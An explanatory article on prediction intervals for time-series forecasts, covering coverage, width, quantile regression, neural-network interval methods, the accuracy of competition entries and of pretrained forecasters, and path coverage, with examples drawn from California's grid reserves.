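# Prediction intervals for time-series forecasts: coverage, width and lower-upper bound estimation

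## Point forecasts, intervals and the terms needed

A prediction interval is a range, with a lower and an upper bound, that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. For example, a forecast of electricity demand between six and seven tomorrow evening might come with a 95% prediction interval of 28,000 to 32,000 megawatts (MW). Epidemiologists, hydrologists, financial risk managers and grid operators all use such ranges because their decisions depend on how far the outcome may stray from the best guess. The usual method is to fit a model, take its best guess and calculate a margin on either side. Since 2011, researchers have also used lower-upper bound estimation (LUBE), which trains neural networks to output the two bounds directly.

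A time series is a sequence of observations at regular intervals, such as the demand on a power grid each hour. Every forecast of a series has an origin, the latest time whose data the forecaster could use, and a horizon, the number of steps from the origin to the time being forecast. With hourly data, a forecast made at noon for 6 p.m. has a horizon of six steps. Chatfield (1998) observed in *Prediction Intervals* that errors build up from step to step, so for nearly all methods they tend to grow with the horizon.

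### What a single number leaves out

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, must decide a day ahead which power plants will stand ready for each hour. Suppose it forecasts a load of 30,000 MW for 6 p.m. (The highest load in its area in the first seven months of 2026 was 43,625 MW, according to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance* (2026).) The 30,000 MW figure is a point forecast, a single number that doesn't show how much spare capacity to hold. A few hundred megawatts of reserve is enough if past forecasts for that hour have nearly always landed within 300 MW of the actual load, but CAISO needs much more if they have missed by 2,000 MW every couple of weeks.

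Deciding how much reserve capacity to buy requires the probability of a shortage, which a point forecast does not give. *Procuring flexible capacity to manage net load uncertainty* (Westendorf, 2023) includes a worked example for net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. In the example, 250 MW of upward reserve covers 70% of past forecast errors, which leaves a 30% chance of a shortage. A shortage costs $1,000 per megawatt-hour, so one more megawatt of reserve would save an expected 0.3 × $1,000 = $300 per megawatt-hour and is worth buying at any price below that.

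CAISO's staff have long allowed for errors in the day-ahead forecast by adding margins by hand. On May 1, 2026, the operator began to buy "imbalance reserves" to cover these errors. Staff made manual adjustments 61% of the time in July 2025 and 19% of the time in July 2026, and CAISO says the reserves contributed to the fall. The amount to buy is based on a forecast of the forecast error. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2024) described the original design, in which a statistical method estimates two levels for each hour: one that the error in net load should exceed only 2.5% of the time, and one that it should fall below only 2.5% of the time. Adding each level to the point forecast gives the two bounds of a 95% prediction interval.

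### The interval and its stated probability

Let y be the future value and L and U the two bounds. The interval has nominal coverage 1 − α if the forecaster intends that

P(L ≤ y ≤ U) = 1 − α.

Here α is the probability that the outcome falls outside the interval, whether above or below it. It is 0.05 for a 95% interval and 0.1 for a 90% one. These percentages are called "nominal" because they are the intended coverage; the share of outcomes that fall inside may be quite different. Hitchcock's lecture notes, *STAT 520*, give an example. A model of monthly temperatures in Dubuque predicts an average of 68.3 degrees for June 1976, and the noise around its predictions has a standard deviation of 3.7 degrees. If errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so the 95% interval is 68.3 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or 61.05 to 75.55 degrees.

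The stated probability applies to one time point. An operator who issues a 95% interval for each of the next 24 hours should expect an average of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 misses a day. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one in a day would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. A band that contains the whole day's path with 95% probability has to be wider and requires other techniques, which Chatfield does not cover.

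A confidence interval is written in the same form as a prediction interval, but it gives a range for a parameter, such as the true mean, rather than for a future observation. Take 100 independent observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The sample mean has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1, so the 95% confidence interval for the true mean is the sample mean ± 1.96. The next observation varies around the true mean with variance 100, and the sample mean varies around it with variance 1. The difference between the next observation and the sample mean therefore has variance 101, so the 95% prediction interval is the sample mean ± 1.96 × √101, or about ±19.7.

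More data shrinks the confidence interval towards zero width: with 10,000 observations it is ±0.2. The prediction interval never gets below ±19.6. If the ±2 confidence interval were used as a forecast range, it would contain the next observation only about 15% of the time. Chatfield explains that a confidence interval concerns a fixed but unknown parameter, while the target of a prediction interval is still a random variable when the forecast is made. He also notes that some texts use "confidence interval" for both, so readers can't rely on the name alone to tell which is meant.

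### Distributions, quantiles and noise

The conditional distribution fully describes how likely different values of six-o'clock demand are, given everything known at the forecast origin. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats point forecasts, intervals and quantiles as summaries of this distribution. A density represents the distribution as a curve, with the area under the curve between two values equal to the probability of an outcome between them. A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability. For example, demand will stay below its 0.975 quantile (also called the 97.5th percentile) with probability 97.5%. The 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound a 95% interval, which statisticians call equal-tailed because the outcome is as likely to fall below it as above it.

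A conditional average takes circumstances into account, which matters when they affect the result. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, contrasts the average of CAISO's forecast errors over the last 180 days with their average when renewable forecasts are high. The 180-day average is the same for a windless night and a gusty afternoon, whereas the conditional average can differ between them. If it does not, the condition gives the forecaster no useful information.

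CAISO (2022) described the uncertainty in its solar forecasts as higher in the middle of the range than at the ends, presumably because broken cloud is harder to predict than darkness or a clear sky. Yet the method then in use set a fixed reserve requirement for any level of net load. Statisticians call noise heteroscedastic when its size varies with circumstances. For such a series, an interval of constant width is too wide when the noise is small and too narrow when it is large.

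Forecasters also distinguish two sources of error. Data noise is the variation that no model could predict from the available information, such as variation in when thousands of households cook. Model uncertainty is the error from estimating the model with limited data. In the example with 100 observations, data noise accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance and model uncertainty for 1. That example is simple, however, because the distribution is known except for its mean.

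With real series, the form of the model is uncertain as well as its coefficients, and Chatfield regards uncertainty about the form as the bigger problem. The effect of estimating the coefficients shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and he thinks it may matter when n is below about 50. As an example of the bigger problem, he cites Draper's 1995 analysis of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Uncertainty about the future given the chosen model made up only about 20% of the predictive variance, and analysts normally count only that part. An interval based on 20% of the variance is about 45% as wide as it should be. If the errors were normal, an interval labelled 95% would then cover the actual value about 62% of the time.

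Oil in the 1980s is an extreme case, but prediction intervals are usually too narrow. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight, 2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman reported tests on a family of models based on exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent observations the most weight. Their nominal 95% intervals may cover only 71% to 87% of later observations, which he attributed to missing sources of uncertainty. One such source is change in the series itself. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (Free Range Statistics, 2016) lists, among other errors, the possibility that a model was right for the historical data but will not stay right. For example, a rapid increase in rooftop solar panels could make a model of electricity demand wrong, and more data from before the increase would not help.

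### Networks, loss functions and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the last week's hourly demand and tomorrow's forecast temperature, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results to another layer that does the same. The last layer outputs one number for a point forecast, or two for the bounds of an interval. A loss function combines the outputs and the observed outcomes into a single number, which is lower when the outputs are better by the designer's chosen standard. Squared error is a common choice for point forecasts. Gradient descent is the standard way to find weights with a low loss. The computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and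 repeats this many times. Some losses give gradient descent no slope to follow. For example, if the loss counts the outcomes that fell outside their intervals, a tiny shift of a bound usually leaves it unchanged.

Training lowers a network's loss on past data, but a flexible network can fit the noise in those data as well as the pattern. Faraway and Chatfield fitted various networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers. The standard deviation of the one-step-ahead forecast errors was typically about twice as large on data not used for fitting as on the training data, and the ratio was larger still for networks with more weights. Intervals based on the training errors would have been about half as wide as they should be.

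### Coverage and narrowness

Good prediction intervals are calibrated, meaning they contain the outcome as often as their nominal coverage implies, and sharp, meaning they are narrow. Achieving either property alone takes no skill. An interval from zero to 200,000 MW will contain California's electricity demand every hour of the year. Issuing that interval in a random 95% of hours, and one at minus 1 MW in the rest, gives exactly 95% coverage without any forecasting. A zero-width interval at the point forecast is as narrow as possible but nearly always misses the outcome.

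On a power grid, wider intervals cost more. CAISO's original design set reserves at the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the error, but in the spring of 2026 it planned to start with the 90th and 10th, the ends of an 80% interval. The Public Advocates Office, which represents consumers within California's utilities commission, wanted the 75th and 25th. In *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026), the Office made a rough estimate of the annual cost of each level by taking the cost from simulated market results for one day, March 12, and multiplying it by 365.

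| Percentiles | Nominal coverage | Cost for the day | Scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and 25 | 50% | $46,000 | $17 million |
| 90 and 10 | 80% | $182,000 | $66 million |
| 97.5 and 2.5 | 95% | $440,000 | $160 million |

One simulated day is weak evidence for a year's costs, and CAISO objected that estimates of this kind ignore what it already spends on similar services under other headings. In its preliminary accounts, the reserves for its own area cost about $8 million from May to July 2026, or about $32 million a year at that rate. The increase in cost between coverage levels in the table is probably a better guide than the totals. If errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval is about one and a half times as wide as an 80% interval (1.96 standard deviations on each side against 1.28), but the estimated cost more than doubles because the operator buys more megawatts and pays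 a higher price for each.

The right level of coverage depends on the cost of an outcome falling outside the interval. The formula used to set CAISO's demand for reserves assumes a penalty of at least $247 per megawatt-hour when reserves run short. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring considers that assumption unlikely to hold, because the real-time market usually has other resources available, and the department recommended starting even below the 90th percentile.

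## How intervals are built from a model, from past errors and from quantiles

After a grid operator chooses a level of coverage, a forecaster has to find the two bounds. Unlike LUBE, the usual methods do this indirectly, deriving the bounds from a model of the series, from past forecast errors or from estimates of individual quantiles. Besher and colleagues tested representative methods under a common protocol on single series, groups of related series and data from many locations. No approach was best in every setting.

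### Deriving the width from a model

In a first-order autoregression, each value depends on the one before it. Take a town that normally uses 500 MW of electricity, and let yₜ be the difference between its demand in hour t and that normal level. The model is

yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where φ is a coefficient between −1 and 1, and the errors eₜ are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Suppose φ is 0.8 and demand is now 50 MW above normal. The forecasts are then 40 MW above normal in one hour, 32 MW in two hours and 25.6 MW in three.

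The one-hour forecast misses by eₜ₊₁, which has variance σ². For two hours ahead, substituting the equation into itself gives

yₜ₊₂ = φ²yₜ + φeₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₂.

The forecast is φ²yₜ, so the error is φeₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₂. In other words, 80% of the first hour's error carries over into the second hour, which adds an error of its own. The variances of independent errors add up, so the total is σ²(1 + φ²). Repeating the substitution gives the variance h steps ahead:

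σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾) = σ²(1 − φ²ʰ) / (1 − φ²).

If the errors are normal, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. With σ = 10 MW, the interval is 32.9 MW wide.

| Hours ahead | Error variance | Standard deviation (MW) | 90% interval (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | ±16.4 |
| 2 | 164 | 12.8 | ±21.1 |
| 3 | 205 | 14.3 | ±23.5 |
| 6 | 259 | 16.1 | ±26.5 |
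| Very many | 278 | 16.7 | ±27.4 |

The width levels off because the effect of old errors fades. Far enough ahead, current demand gives almost no information about future demand, so the interval is the range in which demand usually varies around 500 MW.

When φ equals 1, the model is a random walk and the effect of each error never fades. The variance is then hσ², so it grows without limit as the horizon h increases. A random walk and a model with φ = 0.8 give the same one-hour interval, but at 24 hours the interval is ±80.6 MW for the random walk and ±27.4 MW for the other model. The distinction matters for many real series. In *Card forecasts for M4*, Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020) found that estimates of φ near 1 were common among the 100,000 series used in the 2018 M4 forecasting competition.

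Forecasting software applies the same reasoning to larger families of models. ARIMA models can include more past values and past errors, and they can model the changes in a series (its "differences") instead of its level. Exponential smoothing models have their own variance formulas. The calculation is almost instant, but the width is right only if the model is right, its coefficients are accurate and the errors follow the assumed distribution.

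### Past errors and simulated paths

A forecaster can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring how wrong past forecasts have been. The forecaster goes back to an earlier date, fits the model using only the data available then, forecasts one to 24 hours ahead and records the errors. Repeating this from many dates produces a separate set of errors for each horizon. For a 90% interval, the forecaster takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors at the relevant horizon and adds them to the new point forecast. If those percentiles are −700 and +1,100 MW, a forecast of 30,000 MW gets an interval of 29,300 to 31,100 MW.

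That interval is lopsided because this forecaster's largest errors were mostly underestimates. Building intervals from past errors captures this skewness without specifying a distribution. It also corrects for bias, so if the forecasts are always 200 MW too low, both bounds move up by 200 MW.

Estimating margins from the percentiles of past errors requires a long record. With 19 past errors, the largest is the estimate of the 95th percentile, because the next error has a one in 20 chance of exceeding them all if it is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. Even with 100 independent errors, the true probability of staying below the estimated 95th percentile has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Errors from overlapping forecasts contain less information than independent ones. Conformal prediction also takes its margins from past errors, but adjusts the percentile for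 small samples.

*Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* compares this approach with a model-based one on deaths in 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. At a nominal coverage of 95%, intervals from a negative binomial model (a standard distribution for counts) covered 93% of outcomes over the whole year, while two versions built from past errors covered 91% and 86%. The model's coverage was 85% in winter and 99% in autumn. The better of the two error-based versions stayed between 89% and 94% in every season, so it would have been more reliable for monitoring excess deaths in winter.

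Simulation can also produce the interval. Starting from the town's current 550 MW, the computer draws a random error, applies the autoregression to get a value for the next hour, draws another error for the hour after that, and continues to the end of the day. It repeats this 5,000 times. At each hour, the 250th lowest and 250th highest values bound a 90% interval. If the errors come from a normal distribution, the result matches the formula above, apart from sampling noise. In a bootstrap, the computer draws the errors from the model's past residuals (the differences between fitted and actual values), which preserves any skewness or unusually large errors.

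Simulation works for models that have no variance formula, including neural networks that forecast one step at a time. The simulated paths also show how errors at different hours are correlated, which a forecaster needs to build a band meant to contain the whole day's values. But residuals from the training data tend to be smaller than errors on new data, and simulating every path with the same fitted coefficients ignores uncertainty about their true values. To include that uncertainty, the forecaster has to refit the model to many simulated histories, which multiplies the computing time.

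### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates each bound as a function of the circumstances. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced it in 1978, and the method CAISO uses to set its reserve levels belongs to this family. The forecaster chooses a level τ, such as 0.95, and fits a model whose output q should exceed the outcome with probability τ. The fit minimises the pinball loss:

- τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above q
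- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.95, an outcome 400 MW above q gives a loss of 380, and one 400 MW below q gives a loss of 20. Because of this asymmetry, the average loss is lowest when only about 5% of outcomes lie above q. If 10% of outcomes lie above q, raising q by 1 MW reduces the loss by 0.95 for each of those and increases it by 0.05 for each of the other 90%. Averaged over all outcomes, the reduction is 0.095 and the increase is 0.045, so the average loss falls. When 5% of outcomes lie above q, the reduction and the increase are both 0.0475, so raising q further does not reduce the average loss.

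The general argument takes one line. If F(q) is the probability that the outcome is at or below q, the slope of the expected loss is

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The slope is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, at the τ quantile. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, and the median minimises it.

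Fitting one quantile model at 0.05 and another at 0.95 gives a 90% equal-tailed interval. Both bounds depend on the inputs, so an interval for solar power can be wide on a day of broken cloud and narrow at night. However, few observations determine the extreme quantiles. In a record of 1,000 hours, only about 50 outcomes should lie above the 95% quantile, and a flexible network can overfit to them.

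Separately fitted quantiles can also cross. For example, if straight-line fits give a lower bound of 10 + 0.5x and an upper bound of 2 + 0.9x for an input x, the interval runs from 60 to 92 at x = 100. At x = 10, however, the lower bound is 15 and the upper bound is 11, which is impossible for true quantiles. Crossing is most likely where data are scarce, because each fit extrapolates its own slope. A simple remedy is to sort the outputs. Alternatively, a network can output the lower bound and a width constrained to be positive.

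### Four methods for neural networks

Researchers in the 1990s mostly trained neural networks on squared error, which produces an estimate of the mean but no interval, so they developed four ways of adding one.

The delta method borrows from classical regression. It treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, near the values that training has found. Let g be the list of slopes that show how much the forecast would change if each weight changed slightly, and let J be the table of the same slopes for all the training examples. The variance of the forecast error is then roughly

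σ²(1 + gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g).

The 1 stands for data noise and the other term for model uncertainty, which is larger for inputs unlike those in the training data. For a "network" whose only weight is the mean of 100 observations, every slope is 1, so JᵀJ is 100 and the variance is σ²(1 + 1/100). With σ = 10, the variance is 101, as in the earlier sample-mean example.

The delta method assumes that the noise is normal with constant variance and that training has found weights close to the best ones. It also requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per weight. That is easy for 100 weights, but for a million weights the matrix has a trillion entries.

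The Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the network's weights, usually one that favours small values, and updates it with the training data. Many sets of weights remain plausible, and the spread of their forecasts represents model uncertainty. Forecasters commonly approximate the updated distribution as normal, which gives a formula much like the delta method's. The forecaster has to choose the starting distribution, then either calculate the curvature of the loss for every pair of weights or draw many samples of the weights. Both calculations are slow for large networks.

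The bootstrap method trains many networks, each on a random resample of the training examples. Heskes (1996), in *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, described a version that uses the networks' average output as the forecast and the spread of their outputs as a measure of model uncertainty. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples. Heskes used those to decide when to stop training and to estimate the data noise, because errors on the training examples would have been too small. In a synthetic test, the intervals came closer to their nominal coverage than those of existing methods. The method may require training dozens of networks, while a point forecast needs only one. It also misses errors that all the networks share. For example, if none of them takes temperature as an input, their outputs can be close together and still be badly wrong in a heatwave.

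Mean-variance estimation needs only one network, with one output for the mean μ and another for the standard deviation s. The loss for each observation is

log s + (y − μ)² / 2s².

A smaller s lowers the first term but increases the penalty for each error, and the sum is smallest when s² equals the average squared error for those inputs. The width can therefore vary with the inputs, which the basic delta method does not allow. But the formula assumes normally distributed errors and leaves out model uncertainty. If the network overfits the training examples, y − μ approaches zero and training drives s towards zero too. Heskes objected that an earlier method of estimating both mean and variance relied on having enough data to rule out overfitting, which he considered too strict an assumption in practice.

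Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011) compared the four methods on 12 synthetic and real-world cases in *Comprehensive Review of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals and New Advances*. The delta and Bayesian methods gave the best intervals and the most repeatable results. Mean-variance estimation and the bootstrap needed the least computing and were best at varying the width with the noise. The bootstrap needed little computing even though it trains many networks, probably because each new interval then takes only a quick run of every network, whereas the delta and Bayesian methods need fresh slopes and matrix products.

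They also combined the four sets of intervals, using a genetic algorithm (a search that mutates and recombines candidate solutions) to choose the weights, and called the result "dramatically better" than any single method. But the search minimised a loss function based on interval quality, which gave the combination an advantage over methods that had not been trained on such a function. In the same year, the four researchers published LUBE, which applies this kind of loss function to the network's own outputs.

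### Why the intervals come out too narrow

Most of these methods treat something the forecaster has estimated or assumed, such as the coefficients, as if it were known. Least-squares estimates of φ tend to be too low in short series. With 30 observations and a true value of 0.8, the average estimate is about 0.69. If the town's forecaster uses 0.7, the one-hour interval still covers almost 90% of outcomes, but the long-horizon interval shrinks from ±27.4 to ±23.0 MW and covers about 83%.

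Choosing the wrong model can reduce coverage far more. If the town's demand followed a random walk, the ±27.4 MW interval for 24 hours ahead would cover at most 42% of outcomes. A simulation by Free Range Statistics, in *Five different sources of error* (2016), separates the effect of estimating a model's coefficients from that of choosing the model. It forecast artificial series generated by an ARIMA model. When the software was given the true model's terms and had to estimate only their coefficients, its 80% and 95% intervals covered just under 80% and 95% of outcomes. When it also had to choose the terms, coverage was noticeably lower, and the shortfall grew with the horizon. The author suspects that the main problem was deciding how many times to difference the series, which is the choice between a random walk and a series that returns to its normal level. Both methods had the advantage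 that the data came from an ARIMA model.

The effect of non-normal errors depends on the nominal coverage. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces occasional very large values, and the forecaster knows their standard deviation exactly but assumes they are normal, a nominal 80% interval covers 89% of outcomes and a 95% interval covers 96%. A 99% interval covers 98%, so outcomes fall outside it about twice as often as expected. Heavy tails therefore make intervals too wide at moderate nominal coverage and too narrow only at very high nominal coverage.

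Changes in the series affect every method. If the average level shifts by one standard deviation of the forecast error and the model does not adapt, a 95% interval covers only 83% of outcomes. The best argument for using errors from genuine past forecasts is that they already include the effects of estimated coefficients, a poorly chosen model and heavy tails, though they cannot include the effects of a change that has not happened yet.

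### Coverage in the forecasting competitions

Since the early 1980s, Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions in which forecasters predict withheld values of real series. These competitions provide the longest record of how standard intervals perform. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) covers the 1,001 series of the first competition. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to its theoretical value on the data used to fit the models, but much higher on later observations for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

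The third competition, M3, had 3,003 series. In tests for *Forecast Combination* (2016), automatic exponential smoothing produced 80% intervals that covered 75% of the actual values and 95% intervals that covered 90%. The 80% intervals of automatic ARIMA models covered 74%. The 95% intervals from exponential smoothing therefore missed 10% of the values, twice the 5% a user would expect.

M4 was the first M competition to ask for intervals as well as point forecasts, and 18 of the more than 50 entries supplied them. According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M4 competition*, the organisers ranked the intervals on a score that combines width and misses, and also reported the gap between each method's coverage and 95%. The organisers wrote in the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions* that the two entries with the most accurate point forecasts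 also specified their 95% intervals correctly. They knew of no earlier method that had avoided considerably underestimating the uncertainty. The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network.

The entry by Doornik and colleagues got good coverage from simple models. They withheld the last observations of each series and used them to check their intervals at every horizon. On yearly data, the standard intervals were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead, so they used a formula in which the standard deviation grows faster with the horizon. For a coefficient of 0.8 and σ = 10, the standard deviation three steps ahead is 14.3 under the standard formula and 10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 24.4 under theirs. They then multiplied this standard deviation by a constant that worked well on the withheld data, such as 1.9 for yearly series and 0.7 for weekly ones.

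Doornik and colleagues had no theoretical derivation for the new formula, and they acknowledged that it would not suit all sample sizes. They calibrated the intervals by checking them against withheld data, because the model's own equations had given the wrong widths. Over all 100,000 series, the coverage of their 90% intervals was within one percentage point of the target, although on the hourly series it was off by almost five.

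### Coverage of pretrained forecasters

None of the six pure machine-learning entries in the M4 forecasting competition matched the point accuracy of a simple average of three exponential smoothing methods. Machine learning has improved a great deal since then. Developers now train large networks on huge, mixed collections of series, and users apply them to new series without further fitting. Many of these pretrained forecasters, also called time series foundation models, are trained to output a set of quantiles by minimising the pinball loss.

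Recent evaluations measure the calibration of quantile forecasts in the same way. For each of the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, the evaluators count the share of outcomes that fall below it, then average the absolute gaps between those shares and the nominal levels. If the 10% and 90% quantiles are each five percentage points too close to the centre, the 80% interval covers only 70% of outcomes.

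The table gives this average gap in percentage points. The figures for 81 tasks come from *From Tables to Time* (2025), and those for 55 datasets from *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). Both papers use GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of series from energy, traffic, health, sales and other fields. "Pooled" figures combine all horizons before the gap is measured, so excess coverage at one horizon can cancel a shortfall at another. The last column gives the average of the gaps measured separately at each horizon.

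| Forecaster | Developer | Output | 81 tasks, pooled | 55 datasets, pooled | 55 datasets, by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Salesforce | Distribution | – | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| TiRex | NX-AI | Quantiles | 4.8 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Amazon | Quantiles | 7.3 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | Prior Labs | Probabilities of ranges | 6.6 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | Quantiles | – | 6.4 | 9.2 |
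| TimesFM-2.5 | Google | Quantiles | – | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Amazon | Probabilities of ranges | – | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Sundial-Base | Tsinghua University | Sampled paths | 13.6 | 14.7 | 16.8 |

Sundial's nominal 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Even the better forecasters can cover far too few outcomes on a particular dataset: Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle covered 77%. Training on the pinball loss only partly explains the good results of TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, because TimesFM also outputs quantiles but does worse than Moirai-Large, which outputs a distribution.

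Pooling can hide large coverage errors. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, a smaller version of Moirai had a pooled gap of only 0.8 points, yet its coverage was off by as much as 38 points at some times of day. Errors also grow with the horizon. Averaged over the models, the pooled gap rose from 5.6 points on short tasks (49 steps on average) to 9.7 on long ones (737 steps), and the gap at the worst single step rose from 13 to 30 points. On a few of the datasets, even a perfect forecast would show some error. Solar output at night, for example, is always zero, so all the quantiles of a perfect forecast are zero and every outcome counts as covered.

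Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) were more favourable in *Beyond Accuracy*, concluding that pretrained forecasters are better calibrated than ARIMA models, whose gaps ranged from 13 to 25 points. They tested five pretrained forecasters on six datasets, forecasting 64 steps ahead. On four datasets, including product reviews and reported crimes, the average gap was about five points or less for every pretrained model. On monthly counts of US patents, it was 15 to 26 points, and all the intervals were too narrow.

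The comparison with ARIMA is weak evidence, because a fault in the set-up or the software seems more likely than a general weakness of ARIMA models. ARIMA's intervals in this test were mostly far too wide, the opposite of what the competitions found. They were twice as wide as they should have been even on pure random noise, where the correct interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Averaged over four nominal levels from 20% to 80%, their coverage on that noise was 24 percentage points too high, almost exactly what doubling the standard deviation would produce. The measurements of the pretrained forecasters don't depend on that comparison and are broadly in line with the better results in the table.

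Adler and colleagues also replaced the models' output layers to see whether the type of output mattered. Quantiles, Student's t distributions and mixtures of several distributions were about equally well calibrated. Normal distributions did worse, giving intervals that were consistently too wide. This is consistent with the calculation for heavy-tailed errors, since the test used nominal levels of 80% and below.

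Some models that can predict only a limited number of steps at once make longer forecasts by adding their own median forecast to the data as if it had been observed, then predicting the next block. This discards the uncertainty accumulated so far. In the town example, a model that did this one hour at a time would give a 90% interval of ±16.4 MW at every horizon, which would cover about 68% of outcomes far ahead. A better method is to feed back random draws from the forecast distribution and repeat the process many times, as in the simulated paths described above. Adler and colleagues tried this with 100 paths on forecasts of 256 steps. It gave better calibration than feeding back a fixed set of quantiles, which takes less computing, but the intervals were still too narrow. Two models that can forecast the whole period without feeding back their own predictions, TiRex and YingLong, tended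 to be better calibrated and took less computing.

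## Coverage and how to check it

Forecasters measure coverage by counting how many outcomes fell inside their intervals. For n forecasts with bounds Lᵢ and Uᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the empirical coverage is

PICP = (1/n) Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ and 0 otherwise. The initials stand for "prediction interval coverage probability", though the count only estimates that probability.

If the n cases are independent and each interval contains the observed value with probability p, PICP has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 cases at 95%, that is 0.97 percentage points, so if the true coverage is 95%, PICP will usually be within 1.9 points of it. With 100 cases the margin is ±4.3 points, and reducing it to ±0.5 takes about 7,300 cases.

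Misses in a time series tend to cluster, which makes PICP less precise. If cᵢ has a correlation of ρ with the next value, ρ² with the one after that, and so on, the variance of PICP is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as large as it would be for independent cases. With ρ = 0.5 the variance triples, so 500 cases give only as much precision as 167 independent ones, and the margin grows from ±1.9 to ±3.3 points. Beyond one step ahead, even a perfect model has clustered misses. In the town with the autoregression, the random error at 2 p.m. affects the two-hour forecasts made at both noon and 1 p.m., so they tend to be wrong together.

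PICP also doesn't distinguish misses above the interval from misses below it. If 9% of outcomes land above a 90% interval and 1% land below, PICP is 90%, but an operator that sets its upward reserves at the upper bound will run short in 9% of hours instead of 5%. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, therefore require a share α/2 of outcomes to fall on each side of the interval. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, use a looser definition, under which intervals are valid if they cover at least 1 − α of outcomes, however wide they are.

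### One hour or the whole day

"Coverage" can mean any of four probabilities:

- average coverage: P(L ≤ y ≤ U) over all the circumstances in which the forecaster issues intervals
- conditional coverage: P(L ≤ y ≤ U | x), given the circumstances x at the forecast origin
- coverage at horizon h: the probability for forecasts h steps ahead only
- path coverage: P(Lₕ ≤ yₕ ≤ Uₕ for every h from 1 to H), the probability that all H future values fall inside their intervals

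An operator that buys reserves separately for each hour needs the right coverage at each horizon. Path coverage matters when a miss in a single hour would ruin the whole plan. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of engineers planning maintenance on cloud servers, who need a band that contains processor use throughout the next 24 hours.

Even when intervals have the correct coverage at each horizon, path coverage, the probability that all of them contain their outcomes, can be very low. If 24 hourly intervals each have 90% coverage and their misses are independent, path coverage is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%.

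Positive dependence between hours raises path coverage, the chance that all 24 hours are covered, because the misses fall on fewer days. For example, each hour might have 90% coverage overall but 95% coverage when the previous hour was covered. If only the previous hour matters, path coverage is 0.9 × 0.95²³, or 28%. If the 95% becomes 98%, path coverage rises to 57%. It can't exceed 90%, which it reaches when all the misses fall on the same days. If the misses are spread across days instead, it can be zero, because a 10% miss rate over 24 hours averages 2.4 misses a day, enough for every day to have at least one.

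The Bonferroni correction works under any dependence between misses, because the probability of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate miss probabilities. The forecaster divides α by the number of steps. For 90% path coverage over 24 hourly steps, each interval needs a miss probability of 0.1/24, or nominal coverage of 99.58%. With normal errors, the intervals extend 2.87 standard deviations on either side instead of 1.645, making them 74% wider. Path coverage is then 90.5% if the misses are independent and 99.6% if they all coincide.

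Intervals built from past errors also need a much longer record after the correction. A miss probability of 1 in 240 requires 239 past errors at each horizon, even when the margin is the largest of those errors.

Simulated paths can account for the dependence. For each path, the forecaster divides the size of the deviation from the central forecast at each hour by that hour's standard deviation, then takes the largest result. Multiplying the 90th percentile of these maxima by each hour's standard deviation gives that hour's margin in a 90% band. *Foundation Model Forecasts* notes that such a band reflects the model's own uncertainty, so a formal guarantee requires adjusting the band on held-out data.

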